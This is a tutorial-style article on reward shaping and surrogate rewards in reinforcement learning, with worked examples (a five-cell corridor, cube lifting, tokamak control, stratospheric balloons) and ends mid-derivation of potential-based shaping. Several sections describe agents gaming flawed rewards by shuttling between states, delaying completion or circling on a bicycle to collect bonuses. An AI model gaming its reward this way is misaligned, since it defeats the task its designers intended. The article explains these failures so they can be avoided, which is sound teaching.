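# Reward shaping and surrogate rewards in reinforcement learning when a task has no exact reward formula

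## What a reward function does, and why many tasks come without one

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error in an environment such as a game, a simulated robot or a conversation. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The rule that produces the reward is the reward function, and somebody has to write it. The rule is obvious for a few tasks, but for most the designer starts from a phrase such as "drive considerately" and has to make up a stand-in, called a surrogate reward, which is judged entirely by how an agent trained on it behaves. One way to build a surrogate is reward shaping, which adds further rewards to guide the agent towards a goal it would otherwise rarely reach.

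### A corridor with five cells

Researchers usually model a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

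In one example, an agent moves left or right along a corridor of cells numbered 0 to 4. It starts in cell 0, where a move left leaves it in place. Entering cell 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other move gives a reward of 0, and γ is 0.9.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. "Always go right" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin before every move. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

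G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

An agent that always goes right collects rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. One that turns back once needs six moves and gets 0.9⁵, or about 0.590. Both receive a reward of 1, but discounting makes the slower route worth less.

The value function V gives the return the agent can expect from each state. Under the best policy, the values of cells 0 to 3 are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and cell 4 has value 0 because nothing happens after it. Each value for cells 0 to 3 follows from its neighbour's by V(s) = r + γV(s′), where s′ is the next state. For cell 2, this gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The function Q(s, a) gives the expected return when the first action is also fixed. In cell 2, Q is 0.9 for going right and 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 for going left. An agent that has these Q values can choose the action with the larger one without looking ahead. Many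 learning algorithms try to estimate them from experience, typically starting from zeros.

### Can every goal be a reward?

In the corridor, maximising the reward is the same as doing the task. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is the general claim that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

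Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what it takes. They start from preferences between histories, a history being a whole sequence of observations and actions. Four of their conditions are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern: the preferences must cover every pair of options, contain no cycles, stay the same when both options get mixed with the same third one, and have a break-even point between any better and worse outcome. Those four yield a utility for complete histories. Breaking that utility into a reward for each step takes a fifth condition. Putting the same step in front of two histories must scale the difference between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1, whichever two histories they are. When all five hold, and only then, there is a reward r and a discount γ such that

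u(step followed by h) = r(step) + γ(step) · u(h).

It is easy to have preferences that break the fifth condition. A passenger who shrugs off one hard brake but finds the third intolerable has them, because the badness of a brake then depends on how many others the ride contains. (The designer can often repair this by including a count of past brakes in what the agent observes.)

The theorem is of limited help to someone specifying a task. Bowling and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm can construct the reward from preferences that satisfy the axioms. But the algorithm needs a preference between any two possible histories, or lotteries over histories, and a designer whose only specification is "drive considerately" does not have these preferences.

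### Tasks with a formula and tasks without one

A closed-form reward is a formula over quantities the system can measure whose maximisation is the task itself. Chess has one: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. So does the task of writing a program that passes a given set of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on the program's outputs. (If the real task was to write correct software, the tests are already a surrogate, since a program can pass them and fail elsewhere.)

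Nobody has a formula of this kind for driving considerately, bathing a patient gently or writing a helpful answer. Reasonable passengers would disagree about how large a gap a considerate car should leave, or how long it should wait to let someone merge. Even instructions that sound exact can omit part of what the writer intended. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of methods that write and revise rewards automatically, gives the example of a robot that should lift a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds, but the instruction is only to lift the cube and hold it at the green marker. Two of the study's authors also rated clips of trained agents. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether the agent had completed the task, but only at 0.54 on whether it had done so in the way they expected. The gap is in the direction one would guess, though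 two raters are very few.

Nurses might agree completely on what it means to bathe a patient gently, but there would still be no sensor for pain. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* notes that a camera shows fairly well whether a robot has pressed a button, but images may not contain the information needed to tell whether it has successfully bathed a bedridden patient. A sensor for contact force would help, but it would not measure discomfort directly. Giving a helpful answer involves both problems, because people disagree about what counts as help and because any help happens later, in the reader's life, where the system measures nothing.

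Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives another reason why even carefully designed rewards fall short. Designers check a candidate reward against the situations they think of, but an agent exploring a large environment will reach situations nobody considered, where the formula may favour the wrong behaviour.

### An exact reward that is useless for learning

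Chess and coding tasks graded by unit tests have exact reward formulas, but they can still be very hard to learn from because success shows only at the end. Such rewards are called sparse because they are zero on almost every step.

Sparse rewards do little harm in the corridor. An agent that moves at random reaches cell 4 after 20 moves on average, because a wrong move only delays it. Now suppose a task consists of 20 two-way choices, and the agent receives a reward of 1 at the end if all of them are right and 0 otherwise. Random behaviour succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 episodes on average, and each additional choice doubles the expected number of episodes until the first success. After 100,000 episodes of the 20-choice task, the chance that the agent has succeeded even once is about 9%.

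The reward specifies the task correctly, but every return is zero until the first success, so an algorithm that learns by comparing returns has nothing to learn from at the start. An agent that reliably gets 19 of the 20 choices right receives the same reward as one that gets none right. Rewards become more frequent only once the agent is already good. At 80% accuracy on each choice, it succeeds in about 1.2% of episodes, and at 90%, in about 12%.

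Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observe that the reward matching a task's true metric is often sparse, so practitioners rarely train on it. A dense alternative for the 20 choices would give 1/20 for each correct one. A random agent would then average 0.5, and it could learn each choice more or less separately. But writing this reward requires knowing the right choices in advance. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studies a similar case, among others. In it, an expert who already has the optimal policy and its value function designs rewards that help a learner reach that policy faster. Most designers know much less and have only a rough idea of which intermediate results are promising.

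### The reward design problem

There are therefore two numbers to keep apart. The training reward R is what the learning algorithm receives at each step. The task metric F is the designer's own measure of how well the trained agent did the task. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the two under the names reward and fitness, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* writes the resulting problem as

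R* ∈ arg max over R in 𝓡 of E[ F( A_M(R) ) ].

Here 𝓡 is the set of candidate rewards, and A_M(R) is the policy that learning procedure A produces when it trains in environment M on reward R. The task metric F scores that policy, and the expectation E averages over randomness in training and evaluation. The goal is to choose the reward whose trained agent scores best on average.

For the cube, R might be the sum of three terms that reward reaching, lifting and holding it. F is the share of episodes with a successful two-second hold, so eight successes in ten give F = 0.8. If the designer reweights the lifting term and F rises to 0.9 over enough episodes to rule out chance, the new reward is better. The total reward the agent collected doesn't affect this judgment, and the totals before and after aren't comparable because reweighting changed the scale.

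In this formula, R matters only through the policy it leads to, so a reward is good or bad for a particular learner in a particular environment. Booth and colleagues therefore define an optimal reward relative to a set of learning contexts, each consisting of an algorithm, its settings and an environment. Searching for a good R also takes a lot of compute, because nobody can determine F from the reward's code and each candidate needs at least one training run. A modest search with five rounds of ten candidates, at a million environment steps each, uses 50 million steps. The formula also assumes that F exists. If the task came as a vague phrase, somebody has to construct the metric before there is anything to maximise.

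### Why this is not function fitting

Designing a reward is often unlike supervised regression, because there may be no true reward function to approximate. In regression, the learner has inputs x with known targets y, and it minimises the average squared difference between its predictions and those targets. Roy derives this objective from maximum likelihood, assuming the targets scatter around the prediction with Gaussian noise. A smaller error means a better fit, and one can check the error at each data point.

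Reward designers usually have no correct values to match. Nobody can supply the correct reward for the moment when a car is four metres behind a cyclist. More importantly, even if somebody could, closeness to the correct values would be the wrong criterion. In the corridor, a reward of −1 for every move, including the last, differs from the original by 1 on every ordinary move and by 2 on the final one. It still gives the same best policy, because the agent loses least by going straight to cell 4. Adding 0.25 to the original reward for each entry into cell 3 gives a much closer match, with exact agreement on most moves. But an agent in cell 3 can then step back to cell 2 and in again, forever, for a return of 0.9 × 0.25 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 1.18, which is more than the 1 it gets for finishing. With no time limit, the best policy never reaches cell 4.

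A dense reward stands in for a sparse one for much the same reason that classifiers are trained on a surrogate loss. The aim in classification is to make few mistakes, but the number of mistakes is flat almost everywhere, so it gives the learner no slope to follow. In a two-class problem, for example, a classifier that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.4 still picks the wrong one. The learner therefore minimises a surrogate, commonly cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. Cross-entropy falls from 2.30 to 0.92 over the same change.

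Cross-entropy differs from a surrogate reward in that a low loss guarantees few mistakes. In a two-class problem, every misclassified example has a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.693, because the classifier gave the right answer a probability of one half or less. An average loss of 0.0693 therefore means mistakes on at most 10% of the examples. In general, no such bound connects a surrogate reward with the task metric. The agent that moves in and out of cell 3, for example, earns a high return but fails the task every time. An agent's behaviour also determines which states it meets next, whereas a classifier's examples stay the same while it learns.

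When people score answers or say which of two they prefer, engineers can use ordinary supervised learning to fit a reward model to those judgements. However, a good fit is not enough to predict how an agent trained with that model will behave.

### What is wanted, and how to get it

Booth and colleagues open with a rule from Sutton and Barto's standard textbook that the reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". The rule is sound because a chess agent rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them while losing the game. Knowledge about how to play can instead go into, for example, the agent's initial policy or value estimates.

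In practice, though, most working rewards both state the goal and guide the agent towards it. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They also point out that Sutton and Barto themselves depart from the rule that a reward should only state the goal. For an agent called Dyna-Q+, Sutton and Barto replace the reward r with r + κ√τ, where τ is the time since the agent last tried an action in a given state and κ is a small constant. The added term makes the agent explore and has nothing to do with the task.

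The advice still describes a real danger, but following it to the letter brings back the agent that waits a million episodes for its first reward. Applying it also takes care, because the manner of doing a task is sometimes part of the goal. If the task is "bathe the patient gently", an agent that gets the patient clean by scrubbing hard has failed, so gentleness belongs in the task metric, however hard it is to measure. A bonus for moving the sponge towards the patient's arm belongs only in the training reward, because the designer would happily do without it if the agent found a better way to begin.

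## Turning a loosely worded task into a measure of success and a first reward

Sorting a designer's wishes into a task metric and a training reward goes best in a fixed order:

1. Write the task as one sentence, in the words of whoever wants it done.
2. List what the sentence leaves open: the manner of doing it, what must not happen, how long it may take, and what else may change along the way.
3. Define a task metric that scores whole episodes and includes the answers from step 2.
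4. Fix when an episode ends, how long a time step lasts, and the discount factor.
5. Write the training reward.

If the designer begins at step 5, the code that makes the robot move, the reward is the only record of what they wanted. When the trained robot then does something odd, nobody can tell whether it has failed the task or done exactly what the reward specifies.

### Lift the cube and hold it at the marker

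The robot arm is told to lift a cube and hold it at a green marker. The instruction doesn't specify how close counts as "at", how long to "hold" the cube, how hard the gripper may squeeze, or whether it may knock over the cup next to the cube. Suppose the person who ordered the robot sets these requirements (the numbers are made up, but a real list would look similar). The cube's centre must stay within 2 cm of the marker for two unbroken seconds, and this must happen within ten seconds of the start. The grip force must stay below 20 newtons, and nothing else on the table may move by more than a centimetre.

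An episode is a success if it meets all of these conditions, and the metric F is the share of successes in 100 episodes with the cube starting in different places. At an observed 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so a rise to 83% is weak evidence of improvement. The metric does not include the distance between gripper and cube, so a robot that scooped the cube up from below would rightly pass.

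Next comes the clock. If the robot chooses an action every 0.05 seconds, an episode has 200 steps and the hold takes 40 of them. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives three seconds from now is 60 steps away and counts for 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55 of its value. If an engineer later speeds up the controller to one action every 0.005 seconds and leaves γ alone, the same three seconds are 600 steps and the reward counts for about 0.002. The robot has become short-sighted although nobody touched the reward. To keep the same weight per second, the engineer has to set

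γ_new = γ_old^(new step length / old step length),

which here gives 0.99^0.1 ≈ 0.999.

Only now does the training reward come in. A reasonable first version adds three terms at every step:

r = 0.1 · (1 − tanh(5d)) + 0.3 · min(h/H, 1) + 1.0 · [cube within 2 cm of the marker].

Here d is the distance in metres from the gripper to the cube, h is the height of the cube above the table while the gripper holds it (and 0 otherwise), H is the height of the marker, and the square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if not. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so the first term increases as the gripper approaches the cube. The reward per step rises with each stage, from about 0.1 for touching the cube to 0.4 for holding it at the right height but off to one side, and 1.4 for holding it at the marker. If d is given in centimetres by mistake, tanh(5d) is practically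 1 until the gripper is within a few millimetres of the cube, so the first term gives no guidance before then.

It also matters how the episode ends. If it ends as soon as the robot has held the cube at the marker for two seconds, the best policy under this reward is never to finish. Suppose the cube reaches the marker with 160 steps left. A robot that completes the hold collects 1.4 per step for 40 steps, a discounted return of about 46 from that point. A robot that holds the cube for 39 steps, lets it drift out of range for one step, and repeats this until the time limit collects about 110. If the episode always runs for the full ten seconds, an unbroken hold earns 112, only slightly more than the 110 from drifting, because a step at the marker earns the same whether or not the cube was there on the previous steps.

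A penalty on every step creates the opposite danger. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, the remaining discounted penalty can approach 100, so a robot may do best by crashing early unless the penalty for crashing is larger than that.

### What a domain expert contributes

The person who writes the reward often doesn't know which quantities matter, how precisely anyone can control them, or which states damage the equipment. Nuclear fusion is a good example because physicists supplied all of this knowledge. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network trained in simulation to set the voltages for all 19 control coils of TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland, 10,000 times a second.

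The variables in their rewards come from plasma physics. Slides by Felici (2022) for a fusion workshop list several: the distance in metres from a set of target points to the outer surface of the plasma, the plasma's elongation (height divided by width), whether the plasma rests against the wall or leaves through a crossing point in the magnetic field, and the currents in two groups of coils, in amperes. Another variable is the total current in the plasma. Degrave and colleagues considered it reasonable to keep this current within 5 kiloamperes, about 3% of the final target, and the shape within 2 cm. A much tighter tolerance on the shape would have made little sense, because the method that reconstructs the shape after an experiment is accurate only to about 1 cm.

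Forbidden states became termination conditions, which end the episode and give the agent a large negative reward. Felici's examples are exceeding the current limits and letting the plasma get too far from its target. Degrave and colleagues also marked coil currents near zero as undesirable, a rule an outsider would hardly think of. They did so because TCV's power supplies can get stuck and deliver nothing for a while when the current in a coil changes direction and the controller requests too low a voltage. The trained controller learned to raise the voltage when it reversed a current.

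Amperes and metres cannot simply be added, so each component first went through a function that turns its error into a quality score between 0 and 1. The function leaves some slope even when errors are large, which gives the agent something to learn from early in training. A weighted formula then combined the scores into one reward. One of the formulas they used was the weighted geometric mean,

r = q₁^w₁ · q₂^w₂ · …, with weights that sum to 1.

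Suppose the plasma current scores 0.9 and the shape 0.1, with equal weights. Their ordinary average is 0.5, and improving either score by 0.1 would raise it by 0.05. Their geometric mean is 0.3. It would rise to 0.42 if the shape improved by 0.1, but only to 0.32 if the current did, so the agent gains most by improving the worst score. The weights can counteract this. If the current had three times the weight of the shape, the same scores would combine to 0.52, and the poor shape would lower the result much less. The components, weights and targets differed between plasma configurations. In every case, Degrave and colleagues scaled the total so that a second of perfect control earned a reward of 100, or 0.01 per step.

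They used γ = 0.99, as for the cube, but a step in the tokamak lasts a tenth of a millisecond, so a reward 10 milliseconds away counts for only 37% of its value. Ten milliseconds is still long compared with the vertical instability that the controller has to suppress, which can grow on a scale of about a millisecond.

The physicists measured success separately, by reconstructing the real plasma from magnetic measurements after each experiment and computing its root-mean-square error against the targets. In the basic test the error was 0.62 kiloamperes for the current and 0.75 cm for the shape, well inside both tolerances. They also recommend specifying as little as possible. When the reward covered only the plasma's position and current, the trained controller produced a plasma with low elongation, in which the vertical instability does not arise. A reward that also specified a fixed shape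 might have ruled this out.

Trade-off weights are usually the hardest thing to get from an expert. Michael Littman and co-authors have remarked on how difficult it is to say how bad it is to scuff a wall or drop a clean fork. One way to find a weight is to ask for break-even odds, whose existence is one of Bowling and colleagues' conditions for expressing a goal as a reward. Suppose one way of lifting the cube takes 8 seconds and never drops it, and another takes 4 seconds but sometimes does. How often could the fast robot drop the cube before the expert would prefer the slow one? If the answer is 2%, then 4 seconds saved are worth 0.02 drops, and one drop is as bad as 200 extra seconds. To check this, the designer can ask the same question about a robot that takes 2 seconds, for which the answer should be 3%. An expert who says 10% has no fixed exchange rate between drops and seconds, and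 the designer should know this before setting a weight.

### A smooth reward with a cliff

A training reward can differ from its metric while staying tied to it, as with the stratospheric balloons described by Bellemare (2020). The balloons, from a project called Loon, could only ascend, descend or stay at their height, so they steered by moving between winds. Their task was to remain near a ground station, and the metric is the share of time spent within 50 km of it. The Balloon Learning Environment, a simulator for the same task, calls this metric TWR50 and measures it over two-day episodes, ignoring altitude.

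TWR50 alone would be a poor training reward, since a balloon 60 km away and one 600 km away both get zero. Bellemare's reward, as far as distance is concerned, has the form

r = 1 if d ≤ 50 km, and r = c · 2^(−(d − 50)/100) if d > 50 km,

where d is the distance in kilometres and c is a constant below 1. Outside the circle, the reward halves with every further 100 km, so there is always a reason to drift back.

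The drop from 1 to c at the edge looks crude next to the smooth curve, but it does important work. Suppose there were no drop, so that c = 1. A balloon that sits at 60 km for the whole episode would average 0.93. One that spends 90% of its time inside the circle and the rest at 300 km would average 0.92. The first has a TWR50 of zero and still wins. With c = 0.4, chosen here for illustration, the averages are 0.37 and 0.91. More generally, no moment outside the circle can earn more than c, so a balloon with average reward r̄ must have spent at least (r̄ − c)/(1 − c) of its time inside. For r̄ = 0.91 and c = 0.4, that is 85%. Most surrogate rewards come with no guarantee of this kind, and here it costs one constant. (It holds for the plain average over time. Discounting loosens it.)

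The reward is also flat inside the circle, so the centre earns no more than the edge. The engineers' own controller, StationSeeker, had flown balloons for over 150,000 hours. Google Research's *The Balloon Learning Environment* illustrates a case where StationSeeker heads for the centre and the wind pushes the balloon out of range, while a trained agent stays in range longer by keeping near the edge. A designer might have added a bonus for closeness to the station, because station-keeping seems to mean staying close, but that bonus would have discouraged the agent's solution.

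A metric defined apart from the reward also lets engineers evaluate controllers that were not trained on a reward. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control (2025)* describes a controller that plans its path with a model of the wind and the balloon. This controller achieved 24% more time within the radius than a state-of-the-art reinforcement learning policy. Comparing the two by training reward would have favoured the learned policy, because it was trained on that reward.

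### Tasks that no reward can express

Some tasks cannot be captured by the usual kind of reward, called a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks such rewards can capture. In one version, they treat a task as a set of acceptable policies and ask whether some Markov reward gives those policies a higher return than all the others.

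Their smallest counterexample has two states and two actions. One can picture a robot that passes two shelves and sticks a red or blue label on each. The labels must differ, in either order. At the second shelf, the robot's state does not include the colour it used at the first.

Write x for the reward at the first shelf and y for the reward at the second. The two acceptable policies have returns of

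x(red) + γ·y(blue) and x(blue) + γ·y(red).

The two unacceptable ones have returns of

x(red) + γ·y(red) and x(blue) + γ·y(blue).

Both pairs add up to the same total because each contains every term exactly once, so the two acceptable policies cannot both score higher than both unacceptable ones. If the designer gives the two acceptable policies the same score and no policy scores higher, the two unacceptable ones must also get that score. The same problem arises in a grid where the agent should always move in one direction but may choose which.

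Abel and colleagues tested how often this happens by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. The share with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. They also give an algorithm that finds a reward for a task or correctly reports that none exists. It runs in polynomial time, so the computation needed grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

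However, the algorithm is of little direct use for the cube because it needs a finite environment with known dynamics and an explicit description of which policies are acceptable. A designer who could list those policies would hardly need reinforcement learning. Another of their results, which matters more in practice, is that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This is a reason to know where the robot will operate before choosing its reward.

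The label task breaks the fifth condition in the theorem by Bowling and colleagues. Under that condition, adding the same first step to two histories can never reverse their order. But in this task, blue is better than red after a red label, and red is better than blue after a blue label.

Hard limits cause a different problem. Suppose a factory wants as many cubes lifted per hour as possible, with at most one drop per hour on average. Robot A lifts 100 cubes with one drop, and Robot B lifts 120 with two, so the factory prefers A. Now suppose each robot works half of the time and a careful robot, which lifts 60 cubes and drops none, works the other half. The team with A averages 80 cubes and half a drop, and the team with B averages 90 cubes and one drop. Both teams meet the limit, so the factory now prefers the team with B. Mixing both options with the same third one has reversed the preference,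 which breaks the condition known as independence. Bowling and colleagues use an example of this type to show that no fixed reward reproduces such constraints in general. A designer can replace the limit with a penalty for each drop, which is a different goal, or use a learning method that treats the limit separately from the reward. The balloons had a similar limit, since no new controller was allowed to use more power on average than StationSeeker.

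### Giving the task a memory

A simple way to fix the label task is to include the first colour in the state. The second shelf then becomes two states, "second shelf after red" and "second shelf after blue". The reward can be 1 for blue after red and 1 for red after blue, and the sums above are no longer equal.

Bowling and colleagues show that this works for some goals that look quite different. A designer who dislikes variable results may want an agent to choose the small payment after a large one and the large payment after a small one, so that the total is always the same. No Markov reward produces this unless the state includes the earlier payment. In principle, the state could include the entire history. The reward for each step would then be the change in the history's utility, and the fifth condition would be unnecessary. But a robot that chooses 20 actions per second would soon have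 more history than it could learn from, so in practice the designer has to work out how little of it the state needs.

A reward machine handles this with a small diagram of stages. The machine is always in one stage, certain events move it to another, and each move can give a reward. For the labels, it has a starting stage, a stage for "red used", a stage for "blue used" and an end. Sticking on a blue label in the stage "red used" gives a reward of 1, and sticking on another red one gives 0. The agent sees the stage along with its normal observations, so the reward is Markov again for the agent and standard algorithms apply.

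Rewarding the two-second hold also requires memory. An episode with three separate one-second holds has 60 steps at the marker, and an episode with one two-second hold has 40. The simple hold term gives the first episode more reward, but only the second is a success. A counter of consecutive steps at the marker fixes this. It goes up by one on each step within range, resets to zero when the cube drifts out, and triggers a reward at 40. This is a reward machine with 41 stages, though in practice one would give the agent the count as a single number.

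It is usually easier to show the agent the count than to keep it only in the designer's code, although the theory allows the designer to compute rewards from things the agent cannot observe. In the label task, an agent without a record of the count could still succeed by settling on one of the two orders. But while it was still trying both, its value estimates at the second shelf would average over two situations in which opposite actions are correct.

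Temporal logic is a way of writing such conditions down before turning them into a machine. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The cube task becomes

eventually(count = 40) and always(force < 20 N).

For episodes of finite length, a program can translate formulas of this kind into a diagram of stages. Abel and colleagues mention several proposals to specify tasks for learning agents in variants of this logic. The formula is precise and easy to check against the original sentence, but it makes a very sparse reward because it is either satisfied or not. It is therefore better suited to the metric, while the reaching and lifting terms still provide most of the training signal.

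### Can people without training write either one?

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested the common assumption that stating a goal is more natural than writing a reward. Here, a goal is a list of facts that should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is at the door", and a reward is a table of points for taking a given action while a given fact is true. Fifteen participants, most of them new to AI, watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a block-stacking task and a self-driving car with a passenger. For each video, they wrote both a goal and a reward meant to produce the behaviour shown. The researchers checked each reward by computing the best behaviour under it and comparing that behaviour with the video.

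Of 45 answers of each kind, 21 rewards were correct (47%) but only 8 goals (18%). Four of the correct rewards would have scored other behaviours equally well, and excluding them lowers the figure to 38%. Most of the mistakes in the goals occurred because participants included facts that were true only in the middle of the video, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", when the robot had put it down by the end. They were describing a procedure, which a table of points can express better than a final state can.

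The lead disappeared when the videos were clearer. With five new participants and videos that highlighted which facts stopped being true, 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards were correct. In another version, 15 people gave points only to facts, not to actions, and scored 10 of 15 with both methods. Another 15 participants did the reverse task of predicting behaviour from a specification, and they were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards. These results suggest that the two methods are about equally hard to get right, although 87% of participants found goals easier. Participants took about 1.8 times as long to write rewards and rated the workload at 12.7 out of 20, compared with 9.4 for goals.

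The samples were small, and Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Each environment had six or seven facts, four or five actions and no randomness. More importantly, the participants had already seen the behaviour they were supposed to specify, so they were doing only the last step of the procedure at the start of this section. Someone who wants a patient bathed gently has no such video and has to decide what gentle means first. Still, the study is good evidence that ordinary people can specify rewards. Their common error was to put too much into the specification. A designer interviewing an expert can check for this by asking whether each item on the expert's list should still be true at the end.

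### Weights from imagined episodes

Choosing the weights normally takes many training runs, which are expensive on a physical robot and infeasible for lockdown rules in a pandemic. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) proposes EARS, a method for finding the weights before any agent has acted.

In the first stage, two language models hold a structured conversation, one as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator. From a short description of the task and the code that defines what the agent can observe, they produce a small set of features, such as the share of the population in critical condition or the strictness of the current rules. Each feature is a short Python function. The models also guess the lowest and highest total each feature could reach over an episode.

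In the second stage, the method makes up episodes by drawing a random total for each feature from its range, then asks a person or a language model which of two episodes is better. For the cube, one episode might have 8 seconds at the marker and one drop, and the other 2 seconds and no drops. If h is the value of a second at the marker and d is the penalty for a drop, preferring the second episode means that 8h − d < 2h, so the penalty for a drop is greater than the value of 6 seconds of holding. The next pair might show that it is less than the value of 30 seconds. This resembles the break-even question, except that the program chooses the questions. It picks the pairs whose ranking varies most across the sets of weights that fit the answers so far, and the two episodes differ in at most two features so that they are easy to compare. The final reward is the weighted sum of the features.

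Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on simulated pandemic policy, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, with two known "true" rewards for each. They ranked 500 episodes by the true reward and by the learned one, and measured the agreement from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). They compared EARS with having a language model write a reward directly from the same written description of the objectives. For the insulin reward that puts health risks first, direct writing scored 0.27 with a realistic description, and EARS scored 0.85 with a language model answering the comparisons. This means that roughly 64% of episode pairs were in the right order with direct writing and 93% with EARS. Direct writing did no better with a far more detailed description based on the true reward's code, scoring 0.21 against 0.84 for EARS. The gap was smaller for the insulin reward that puts costs first,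 at 0.79 against 0.89, and direct writing was better in one of the traffic tests. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

The idea is attractive because many people who cannot write down a weight can still say which of two outcomes they prefer. But no human answered any of the comparisons in the tests, and some of the made-up episodes are physically impossible, which may confuse people more than it confuses a language model. In a separate set of tests, a simulated person using the true reward supplied the labels, and EARS again did well overall. However, the researchers had fitted that simulated person to the ranking of the same 500 episodes they later used for scoring, so the result is less independent than it looks.

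They also trained no agents on the finished rewards, because training took too much compute in these environments. The 500 episodes came from agents at various stages of learning the true reward, and an agent trained on a slightly wrong reward may find behaviour that hardly appears in those episodes. In the corridor, episodes from agents learning to reach cell 4 would rarely show an agent stepping in and out of cell 3 until time runs out, which is what the faulty bonus encourages. For now, EARS looks like a way to get a first set of features and weights with little compute, but the designer still has to train an agent on them and measure F.

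## Adding progress rewards without changing the best policy

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and then also steer it to a goal. The goal was 1,000 metres away, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), so a beginner that kept falling over had almost no chance of reaching it by luck. In their first experiments, they therefore rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their explanation in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

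On each lap of a circle with a radius of 50 metres, the bicycle gets about 100 metres closer to the goal and then moves about 100 metres away again. If the agent were rewarded for each metre it got closer but not penalized for moving away, ten laps would earn as much as the whole trip, and the agent could earn more by continuing to circle.

### The same fault in the corridor

Suppose the designer of the five-cell corridor adds 0.3 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step back. An agent in cell 3 can enter cell 4 for 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. It can also shuttle between cells 2 and 3 forever, as it did under the earlier bonus for entering cell 3, for a return of

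0.9 × 0.3 / (1 − 0.9²) = 0.27 / 0.19 ≈ 1.42.

The best policy now walks to cell 3 and shuttles between cells 3 and 2 without ever finishing.

With a bonus of b per step, finishing from cell 3 earns 1 + b and shuttling earns about 4.74b, so shuttling is better once b exceeds about 0.268. A designer who tries 0.25 will see nothing wrong, because this bonus, unlike the earlier one, also rewards the last step into cell 4. If they raise the bonus to 0.3 to speed up learning, the best policy no longer reaches the goal. The threshold depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, shuttling earns almost 50b, so even a bonus of 0.021 is too large.

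Making the penalty for a step back equal to the reward for a step forward is nearly the right fix, but it doesn't account for discounting or specify what should happen when the episode ends.

### Rewards from a potential function

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that never changes which policies are best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which says how promising the state is. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the task reward R plus

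F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

They proved that a policy is optimal for R + F if and only if it is optimal for R. This holds even for badly chosen potentials, subject to some conditions on how episodes end.

In the corridor, let the potentials of cells 0 to 3 be 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Cell 4 gets 0 because the episode ends there. The four steps to the goal then earn these shaping rewards:

| Step | Calculation | Shaping reward |
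|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.9 × 0.25 − 0 | 0.225 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.5 | 0.175 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.75 | −0.75 |

The discounted progress rewards sum to 0.225 + 0.18 + 0.14175 − 0.54675 = 0. The negative reward on the last step cancels the positive rewards on the first three, so the direct route keeps its return of 0.729.

A step back from cell 3 to cell 2 now earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.3. Starting at cell 3 and moving back and forth between the two cells forever therefore earns (−0.3 + 0.9 × 0.175) / 0.19 = −0.75, while finishing earns 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Finishing is better by 1, the same difference as without shaping.

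### Why the potentials cancel

Take any episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on until it ends in s_N. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

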